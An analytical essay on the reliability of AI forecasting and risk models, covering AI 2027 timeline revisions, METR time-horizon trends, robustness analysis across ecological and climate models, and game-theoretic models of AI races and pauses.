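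At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier timelines model with the AI Futures Model. The new model ties time horizons to effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, rather than to calendar time. In its central case, each doubling of the horizon takes 8% less effective compute than the last. The milestone also changed to an "automated coder", the point at which a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

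By August 2026 the group was moving away from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement about the shape of the curve leads to vastly different forecasts. They preferred to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. Going from an excess of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. This curve doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, and its threshold is easier to interpret. The starting value is less certain, though, because it rests largely on surveys of AI companies' own staff.

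Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this meant AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts they made with the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

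All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their methods was to keep the existing model and discard every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This method assumes that the model's inputs were wrong, not its equations. If the equations caused the error, the remaining runs are the ones whose inputs happened to compensate for it, and there is little reason to trust their later predictions. Lifland and colleagues also considered changing the model but reached no strong conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the new forecast does not depend on discarding runs.

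The new dates are close to those in the original story, but this doesn't show that the April 2025 equations were right. Those equations gave 2027 partly because of a bug, and they gave 2029 once it was fixed.

### What the measurements can settle

Measured task lengths have grown faster since the scenario came out. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported about tenfold annual growth, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months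 and that the best systems could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Forecasters who expected steady growth were too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for the previous record holder. That estimate was uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

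This rules out growth at the old long-run pace but does not yet distinguish between the two main curves. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI 2027 curve goes through 5.4 doublings, an average of one every 3.6 months, which matches METR's figure for steady growth. From here the curves diverge quickly. Starting from tasks that take a working week, steady growth reaches ten-year tasks in about 32 months, in the middle of 2029. On the AI 2027 curve, the next doubling takes two and a half months and ten-year tasks arrive in about 16 months, early in 2028. The doubling time was about the same in early 2026 as in November, which favours steady growth, but both figures average over many AI systems, so a recent change would barely affect them.

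People have also tested the wrong curve. In August 2025 GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) took this as strong evidence against AI 2027, whose published graph showed four hours at the end of that year. Lifland had already confirmed to titotal that the timelines model did not produce that graph. The model's equation, before the speed-up from AI research, gives 28 minutes for August 2025, and so does steady doubling every 4.5 months.

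The measurements also depend on structural assumptions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is a modest problem for a forecaster, since a factor of 2.3 is about four months of growth.

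The time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems passed through the two-to-30-minute range at about the time growth seemed to speed up, so the uneven scale may explain some of the acceleration. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because horizons have since grown far past 30 minutes without slowing.

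The equations may also omit a factor. METR's November update included work without a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. If automating research requires that kind of judgement, the time horizon measured on coding tasks could go to infinity without any AI system becoming a superhuman researcher.

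### Almost the right equations

A modeller might hope that equations which are nearly right give answers that are nearly right. Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argued in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that this can fail badly. Their example is a pond of fish. If p is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum, the model for next year's is

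model: 4p(1 − p)

The true rule differs slightly. Writing q for p(1 − p), it is

truth: 3.92q + 0.32q²

If the model and the real pond start at the same level, they never differ by more than half a percentage point a year later. If both start at 30% full, the model puts the pond at 99.4% after three years, and the true level is 99.3%. After eight years the two levels are 45% and 35%, and after ten they are 4% and 35%.

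Equations like these are chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting population would do similar damage. Forecasters cope with that error by spreading probability over the possible starting populations, running them all forward, and reporting the resulting distribution, which is reliable if the equations are exact. Frigg and colleagues found that with the slightly wrong equations, the distribution gives high probability to populations that the pond rarely has, and anybody who offered bets at those odds would be ruined. Frigg, Smith and David Stainforth used this argument against the British government's 2009 climate projections, which gave probabilities for local weather in 25-kilometre squares into the 2080s.

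Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that the fish example proves less than this. One chosen pair of equations shows that small errors can ruin a forecast, but not that they usually do, or how soon. The general theorems about unstable equations don't fill the gap, because they establish that a small change can alter a system's behaviour in some respect, but not how large or fast the effect is. Climate projections also concern averages over decades, which may survive errors that ruin a forecast for a particular day. These objections seem right as far as they go, but someone still has to test whether each model is fragile in this way.

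Most toy models of AI risk are not chaotic. In Bostrom's cut-off formula, for example, a slightly wrong equation gives a slightly wrong cut-off. But the choice of equation can matter a lot even without chaos. The AI 2027 curves are smooth, yet two equations that match for 19 months can differ by more than a year on the date people care about.

### Model-land

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith's *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) uses "model-land" to mean the hypothetical world where a model's assumptions hold exactly. In model-land, a 90% range contains the truth nine times in ten, and the policy the model identifies as optimal is optimal. Neither is guaranteed in the real world, and running more simulations only describes model-land more precisely.

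They describe two ways out of this problem. One is to make repeated predictions and see how far off they are. Weather forecasters can do this daily, and people forecasting AI timelines can do it more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. Such comparisons show how fast AI is improving, but they can't test Bostrom's or Jones's catastrophe probabilities, which imply no predictions that anyone could check along the way.

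The other way to allow for wrong equations is to use expert judgement about how far to trust the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013 by giving only "at least 66%" probability to ranges of warming that contained 90% of its models' results. The panel could draw on decades of comparing climate models with measured temperatures. Lifland had much less evidence when he made a similar adjustment. By his account, the AI 2027 timelines model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he put his own at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he thought that had been wise, but by November events had moved the other way. Unknown errors are a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, whereas moving it later assumes we know the errors made it too early.

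### Adding a switch

The usual remedy is to treat the choice of equations as another input. The analyst adds a switch between sets of equations, assigns a probability to each setting, and draws a setting at random for every run. The switch then has a Sobol index like any other input, and its first-order index is Draper's between-model share of the variance. The AI 2027 model had such a switch, which gave 10% probability to growth that gradually slows.

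If steady growth and the accelerating curve are equally likely, and the first doubling time has the forecasters' range of 2.5 to 9 months, then the choice of curve accounts for about 12% of the variance in when AI reaches one-month tasks, and 26% for ten-year tasks. Its share grows with the length of the extrapolation. On these assumptions, uncertainty about the doubling time still matters more to the forecast than uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

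Those percentages depend on which curves are in the list. If the forecaster adds the last of the six, on which horizons level off at ten hours, some runs never arrive, so the average date and its variance no longer exist. The forecaster would have to report the probability of arrival by a given year instead, and that probability would depend on how much weight the sixth curve gets. The forecaster can't determine that weight by fitting past data, because a curve that levels off looks like an exponential until shortly before it does.

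A switch also covers only the structures that someone thought of. The August 2026 model had several rival ways of setting its finishing line and a distribution for every important input, yet its forecasts gave less than 4% probability to what METR reported in November. A modeller can add a setting for "none of these", as Grossi did with a fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has imagined. That is more honest than leaving it out, but the setting has no equations, so it gives no date or catastrophe probability, and its weight is a guess. Whether to act on such a model depends on the stakes, because, as *The practical value of flawed models* points out, extreme uncertainty still leaves a real chance that very capable AI comes early.

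## Does agreement among several models make a conclusion more credible?

Comparing rival equations shows how far models disagree, but people also compare models to find conclusions they agree on, and trust those. The population biologist Richard Levins gave the best-known defence of this practice in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model contains artificial assumptions, so there is always some doubt about whether a result comes from the model's essentials or its simplifications. Levins proposed building several models of the same thing, with different simplifications but a common biological assumption. If they give similar results, the modeller has a robust theorem, which depends little on the details of any one model.

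Robustness analysis means checking whether models with different simplifications give the same result. Diamond and Saez made a similar check one of their conditions for using theory in tax policy. Philosophers disagree about how much passing such a check proves.

### The Volterra principle

The standard example comes from ecology. During the First World War, people fished less in the Adriatic Sea and the share of predators in the catch rose. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a pair of equations, which Alfred Lotka found independently:

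prey: dV/dt = rV − aVP

predators: dP/dt = abVP − mP

V and P are the numbers of prey and predators, r is the rate at which prey multiply, a is the rate at which predators catch them, b is the number of new predators that each captured prey makes possible, and m is the predators' death rate. Both populations rise and fall in cycles. Their long-run averages are the levels at which neither would change:

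average prey = m/(ab)

average predators = r/a

A general pesticide, which kills predators and prey alike, lowers r and raises m. This reduces the average number of predators and increases the average number of prey, a result known as the Volterra principle. Fishing acts like a pesticide, so less fishing favours the predators. Rice farmers have seen the same effect when heavy spraying killed the natural enemies of an insect pest, the brown planthopper, and its numbers rose sharply.

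Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, checks the principle in three models. The first is Volterra's own. The second adds crowding, which slows the growth of the prey as their numbers approach a limit. The third also limits how much each predator can eat. The table illustrates these models with r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, and a pesticide that lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. Crowding limits the prey to 2,000, and a predator can eat at most 20 prey a year. The last row is an extra model, in which predators also kill one another in fights.

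| Model | Prey before | Prey after | Predators before | Predators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's equations | 500 | 700 | 100 | 80 |
| With crowding | 500 | 700 | 75 | 52 |
| With crowding and limited appetite | 575 | 862 | 82 | 56 |
| Volterra's equations with fights | 2,500 | 2,300 | 100 | 80 |

The principle holds in all three of Weisberg's models. Other features of Volterra's equations are less robust. For example, their endless cycles disappear if crowding has any effect.

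Weisberg describes robustness analysis as a procedure with four steps:

1. Examine a varied group of models and find a result that they share.
2. Find the common structure that produces the result.
3. Interpret both as claims about the world and state the robust theorem: other things being equal, if this causal structure is present, this result follows.
4. Vary the models further to find out what breaks the connection.

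The structure behind the Volterra principle is that the number of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey breed, and the number of prey depends mostly on how fast the predators die.

The model with fights shows why the last step matters. Before spraying, predators die at a rate of 2.5 a year, 0.5 from natural causes and 2 from fights. The pesticide adds 0.2, but it also reduces the number of predators, so deaths from fights fall to 1.6. The total drops to 2.3, and the prey decline by 8%. The prey's share still rises because there are more prey per predator than before, but a farmer who wants fewer pests cares about the number of prey.

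This case doesn't contradict Weisberg's theorem, which requires the number of prey to depend mostly on the predators' natural death rate, and here it no longer does. A looser version, quoted in *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021), requires only that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Both are true here, yet the prey decline. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen point out that failing to establish robustness can also be valuable, and here the failure shows an ecologist which fact about the predators to measure.

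### Numbers, factors and mathematical form

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it survives changes to the numbers in the equations, structural robustness if it survives adding or removing a causal factor such as crowding, and representational robustness if it survives a change in the kind of mathematics. They tested the last kind by replacing the equations for whole populations with simulations of individual animals, each following its own rules. They found that the Volterra principle has all three kinds of robustness.

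Most published checks on toy models of AI risk vary only the parameters, as Jones did in the Monte Carlo simulation of his safety budget. Comparing Jones's 2024 model with Bostrom's goes further, because the first describes economic growth and the second life expectancy. Both support the theorem that if AI lowers death rates a lot, and extra years of life keep most of their value, then the cut-off risk is high, other things being equal. The theorem gives no reason to think that AI will lower death rates. A minister should ask medical researchers about that, and not treat the agreement as two separate pieces of evidence for a high cut-off. Models of an AI race are a harder test, because their assumptions about the competitors are very different.

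### Agreement among false models

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement among models proves very little. As Weisberg explains their argument, a result that every model implies must be true if at least one of the models is true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, agreement is no evidence for the result, because false assumptions can lead ten models to the same false conclusion as easily as one. Modellers turn to robustness analysis because they know their models are false, so on this view it can't support their conclusions.

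Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answers that most models are partly true. Each has a core, C, which the modellers believe or want to test, and a variable part, V, which they add for convenience. If C and V₁ together imply the result R, and so do C and V₂, and so on, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) imply R

If the list covers every possibility, C alone implies R, even though most items on the list are false. Modellers still need observations to determine whether C is true. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) contains a similar defence for cases where the simplifications cover the space of possibilities in a specific way.

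This reply is logically sound, but its condition is hard to meet. Crowding might slow the prey's growth in many ways, and Weisberg's formula describes only one of them. None of his three models includes fights. Levins accepts that an incomplete list of alternatives brings more confidence rather than certainty, and that a wider range brings more of it.

Weisberg concedes more to Orzack and Sober. He holds that robustness analysis finds a theorem but does not confirm it, and that confirmation comes from earlier success in describing similar things with the same kind of mathematics. Ecologists have fitted equations like Volterra's to real populations for decades, so they can expect most consequences of the equations to hold in a lake. Nobody has comparable experience with equations for an AI takeover. Weisberg also suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares a structure, the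 real system very likely has it too. That seems wrong unless the modellers had independent evidence for the structure, since the models contain it only because the modellers put it there.

In 1991, Nancy Cartwright criticized a related practice in econometrics, where researchers often estimate a relationship with several different equations and trust the findings that hold across them. The equations contradict one another, so at most one is right, and agreement among the wrong ones seems to add no support. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) gives an example that shows this objection is too strong. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which one, and everyone in the room names the same suspect. Most of them must be guessing or lying, but if the witness is honest, the suspect is guilty, because the witness is among those who named him. This reasoning depends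 on knowing that there is a witness in the room, and modellers of AI catastrophe don't know that any of their models is right.

*Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) summarizes and answers a broader objection that Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova made in 2011. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that agreement among models supports a claim about causes only if the modellers have shown that none of their false assumptions matters, which modellers almost never do. In one model of how forests change, for example, the modeller checked the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but not other false assumptions. Models also tend to share idealizations because modellers build them with the same tools. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, which can suggest templates like those that Alexandrova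 and Northcott found in the design of spectrum auctions, but that only empirical tests can confirm them.

Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that only reality could meet such a standard, and that a model can represent a cause without being true in every detail. They separate assumptions about the cause under study, which should be fairly realistic, from those that modellers add only to keep the mathematics manageable. For example, economists who study why firms cluster have assumed either that transport costs rise in a straight line with distance or that part of each shipment melts on the way. Firms cluster under both assumptions when transport is cheap, so the result doesn't depend on the melting. Each assumption tested this way adds a little confidence.

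Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that even when modelers share a common toolbox, rival researchers still have good reason to show that a result is fragile. They concede that robustness analysis will not help if a field never questions its core assumptions. Toy models of AI risk have had few academic rivals so far, and some of the most useful checks on Bostrom's model and the AI 2027 timelines model came from volunteers on blogs and forums.

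### How much three agreeing models add

A short calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose each of three models returns a certain result with probability 0.9 if a claim about the world is true, and 0.3 if it is false. A minister starts by giving the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. One model's result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, which is 3. If the models are independent, the minister can multiply three times:

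independent models: 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, which means 75%

If the result comes from an assumption that all three contain, the models succeed or fail together, and the minister can multiply only once:

shared assumption: 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, which means 25%

Chamley's and Judd's proofs of a zero tax rate on capital relied on the same assumption about a steady state, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent proofs would be.

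The minister will rarely know whether the three results are independent or come from a shared assumption. If there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption produced all three, the probability that the conclusion is true falls from 75% to 60%. If the chance is 50%, the probability falls to 36%.

Agreement among more models makes a conclusion more credible only up to a point. If there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption makes all the models agree whether or not the conclusion is true, the conclusion has a 68% chance of being true when five models agree, but only 32% when thirty do. Independent models that each miss a true claim one time in ten would hardly ever be unanimous in a group of thirty, so if all thirty agree, there is a 90% chance that a shared assumption is responsible.

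For AI risk, the 0.9 and 0.3 would also be guesses, because there are no past catastrophes to check a model against.

### Can models be independent?

In her 2021 paper, Harris argues that models can almost never have the independence that the 75% requires. She contrasts them with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person on them almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because that weight causes the readings. Once we know the weight, one scale's reading doesn't help us predict the next. Models don't measure the world in this way. Suppose we know that a pesticide raised the number of prey in a real lake, and then learn that one model implies this. We should now expect the same from another model with the same core, so the results are not independent.

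Harris also considers a weaker requirement, that the results be independent once we know that the core causes the result. This is more plausible, since we would then already expect both models to give it. However, most models in a group share convenient simplifications, and the ones that differ often compete. If a model with one formula for the predators' appetite gives the right result, that is some evidence against a different formula. Her best candidates for independence are models in different mathematical forms, such as Volterra's equations and simulations of individual animals. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, doubts that the principle rests on independent models and argues that they amount to one general model. That weakens the argument from agreement but strengthens the theorem, since one general proof is better than several special ones.

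*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, concedes that the independence condition fails but argues that agreement still has some value. We expect the second model to give the same result because we now suspect that the core is responsible, and that suspicion is the gain in confidence that robustness analysis is supposed to provide. High confidence requires every assumption in the models to be either true or shown to make no difference. This distinction between a gain in confidence and high confidence seems right, and it limits how much weight agreement can carry in policy. A small gain is enough for a government to choose which assumption to study next, but halting AI development requires much more confidence.

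Orzack and Sober returned to the subject in 2025 with Brian McLoone, arguing that a derivation is a matter of logic and that learning a logical truth should not change what a perfectly rational person believes about the world. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that real people don't know everything that follows from their assumptions. Judd's model supports him, since economists took three decades to find out what it implied about taxes. Lehtinen adds that a new derivation teaches modellers something only if they had real doubts about the assumption it removes. What they learn also concerns only the link between the core and the result, so they still need data to show that the core describes the world.

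### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach's account in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) does not require independence. His main example is the constant jittering of tiny particles in water, which the botanist Robert Brown saw in pollen grains in 1827. Brown then found the same motion in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out the explanation that the pollen moved because it was alive. Later experiments changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The experiments shared most of their features, so they were far from independent, but each eliminated a rival explanation. Few alternatives remained by 1905, when Einstein explained the motion as the effect of molecules striking the particles.

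On this account, a further model makes a result more credible if it drops a doubtful assumption and still reaches that result. One such model adds more support than ten that keep the assumption. Bostrom's eight-month delay fails this kind of test, because it grows to about 11 years when the actual number of deaths replaces his constant death rate.

In her 2025 paper, Harris argues that agreement among models differs from agreement among experiments. The existence of molecules can explain why particles move as they do in an experiment, but a fact about the world cannot by itself explain why an equation has a certain consequence. Suppose several epidemic models imply that a public health measure would end an outbreak. The measure's real effectiveness explains their agreement only if the models are also adequate for the question, and their adequacy is not due to luck. Their agreement therefore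 supports the claim that the measure would work only for someone who already thinks the models might be adequate.

### When climate models agree

Climate research is a good test of these ideas because much policy depends on it. Pirtle et al. (2010) found 118 articles in six leading climate journals whose authors drew confidence from agreement between models, although the field had not evaluated how independent the models were.

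In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked whether agreement among models on an interesting prediction about future climate makes the prediction likely to be true, should make scientists significantly more confident in it, or makes their evidence for it more secure. She found that agreement among the models of the time justified none of these conclusions. To show that a prediction is likely to be true, for example, scientists would need good reason to think that at least one of the models is right about it. But research groups had not designed their models to cover the plausible possibilities, and the models can share errors. Parker's finding does not cast doubt on global warming, which basic physics and observations support. She thought arguments from model agreement had better prospects in some other fields.

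Eric Winsberg, who defended climate projections against the fish-pond argument, later applied Schupbach's account to them. Suppose a simulation implies that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2°C. The result might come from the simulation's coarse grid, so researchers can halve the size of the grid squares and run it again. It might also come from the formula for clouds, which are too small for the grid to represent directly. If the result holds with a different cloud formula, that explanation becomes less likely.

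Harris replies that cloud formulas are incompatible descriptions of the same process, which creates a dilemma. If the difference between them matters, at most one simulation can be adequate, so the adequacy of both can't explain their agreement. If the difference doesn't matter, the simulations were bound to agree, and the second run ruled nothing out. She adds that Schupbach's conditions fail either way, even when scientists don't know which is the case.

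That last step is doubtful. Scientists who don't know whether the cloud formula matters have two explanations to consider. Either the warming comes from the first formula, or both simulations are adequate and the warming is real. Only the first explanation predicts that a different formula will change the result, so an unchanged result is evidence against it. This fits Lehtinen's view that a check is informative only when its outcome is in doubt.

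Even a successful check of this kind rules out only one rival explanation for the agreement. Changing the cloud formula cannot reveal an error caused by a process that every climate model leaves out. Dethier describes an apparent consensus among philosophers that agreement among models does not significantly confirm claims about the future climate. He attributes the problem to relying on agreement, not to the models, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative. One alternative is to compare each model with measurements, as the AI 2027 forecasters did when they revised their timelines to fit METR's estimates.

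## Do models of an AI race agree on what to do?

Through the second half of 2026, AI companies and their critics argued about "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety work can keep up. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with an employee's access, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. Rival company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, voiced support. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

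The usual objection is that if one company slows down, a rival will press ahead. Game theorists have modelled this problem since 2013. Two of the four models below date from 2026, and the paper presenting one of them opens with Amodei's proposal. Each model is solved for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's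 AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford precautions only up to the point where the two are equal:

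s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which means s = Δ/e

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 30% safety, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
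| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether it needs to. Once everyone's capability is public, even a strong team cuts corners if a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. But in the second column, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to total ignorance, because people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Companies now know much more about their own position, so the relevant comparison for policy is between private and public knowledge.

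### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, with the same choices and payoffs as before, and

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where exp is the exponential function, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is decisiveness. When m is 1, a state that gives up a tenth of its safety against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 52%. When m is 6, the same sacrifice raises it to 65%.

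Total ignorance is still the safest condition. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on m, which measures how decisive a small lead is. In the main example, which has an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Under public knowledge, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when m is high.

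The paper illustrates both effects with history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. Public knowledge might have prevented that race. But the public launch of Sputnik started the space race. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations, and they acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure. A government that wants to use the result must therefore guess decisiveness (m), which determines whether disclosure helps or harms.

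### Race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, or to pause, which carries none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe costs both states C. For two equally capable states, the equations reduce to two thresholds:

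a mutual pause is stable if C ≥ W × [1 − exp(−B)] / 0.3 − 1

pausing is best whatever the rival does if C ≥ 0.85W × [exp(B) − 1] / 0.3 − 1

B is 0.15/σ, where σ measures uncertainty. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A moratorium can therefore serve both states' self-interest once they think catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Four "strategic worlds" follow.

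| World | Who pauses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Nobody | Equal states, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both or neither | Equal states, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both | Equal states, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | Only the leader | Leader ahead by 0.2, C from 1.4 to 3.6 |

In the Trust world, each state will pause if it expects the other to, so diplomacy could decide the outcome. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty lowers both thresholds. For example, raising σ to 0.2 brings them down to about 0.8 and 2.2.

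The modelled "moratorium" is weaker than the term suggests, because a state that pauses can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then completely safe. Pausing slows the state relative to its rival but causes no delay, whereas in Bostrom's timing model people die because of delay. The 15% is also a judgement by Roussel and colleagues, based on surveys of researchers. At 5%, the threshold for a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

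They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and AI safety summits. Those are signs that more people are worried, but people may be worried because they think catastrophe is more likely, rather than worse. None of the evidence shows whether any government puts C above 1.6.

### Outrunning safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race that unfolds over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. Developing at full speed adds α to the growth rate of a firm's own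 profit and subtracts β from its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

In the simplest case, the hazard is constant. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at g times that rate if both keep pace with safety. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and pacing is better for both only if the hazard is at least that high. A firm ahead of a rival who always races would give up more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, so it keeps racing unless the hazard is even higher.

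Suppose that a firm's own racing adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's racing takes away 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Below a hazard of 5% a year, firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. These cutoffs depend on how strongly development changes the growth of profits, not on how large the profits are. If both effects tripled, to 60% and 30% a year, firms could not sustain pacing at any hazard below 15%.

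Those percentages describe what firms would do, not what anyone should accept. In the model, disaster affects firms only by ending their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms counted the harm to everyone else. Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier, because firms then gain less growth by racing.

If a firm in this model can hide its newest AI for a fixed time before deploying it, it can break a pacing arrangement and build up a lead before its rival notices. With the numbers above and a 15% discount rate, firms facing a 6% hazard can sustain pacing if the secret period is shorter than about two years. At 5.1%, it must be shorter than about ten weeks. The threat of a race deters each firm from breaking the arrangement, and this deterrent weakens as detection gets slower. Transparency does not guarantee restraint, though, because racing remains an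 equilibrium however short the secret period is.

### What survives

| Claim | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest can be enough for restraint | Yes, if the leader is far ahead | Yes, if luck matters enough | Yes, if catastrophe costs enough | Yes, if the hazard is high enough |
| A costlier disaster brings more caution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
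| The race is more dangerous when a rival's success hurts more | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, pacing gets easier |
| Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger | Yes, at high enmity | Only if small leads decide the race | Not modelled | No, it makes pacing easier |

The models disagree about transparency largely because they define "capability" differently. In the two older models it is an endowment, like a country's wealth, and nobody can see a rival's safety choices until the race is over. Players who learn about capabilities therefore learn how tempting it is to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability is the sum of past development, so a firm that sees its rival's capability learns whether the rival has been racing. The firms also interact repeatedly, so they can respond to what they learn. Emery-Xu and colleagues had already noted that information plays a different role when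 players can make agreements and react to each other's behaviour.

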